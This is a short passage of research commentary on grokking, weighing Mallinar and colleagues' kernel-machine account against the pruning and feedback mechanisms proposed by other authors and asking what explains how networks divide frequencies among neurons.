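Mallinar and colleagues conclude that neither weight size, a particular optimiser, nor a change from fixed to learned features can explain grokking in general. This holds if it means that grokking does not require any of them. The kernel machine has no weight decay and no training error after a fit, so neither the pruning described by He and colleagues nor the feedback proposed by Pracher and colleagues can operate in it.

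These mechanisms could still operate in networks, which may reach similar features by another route. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model learn from the sensitivities collected in G. In their networks, training without regularisation failed, but penalising the size of G led to grokking, much as weight decay did. This supports a connection, but G does not determine how a network divides the frequencies among its neurons. Explaining that still requires analysing the weight updates.
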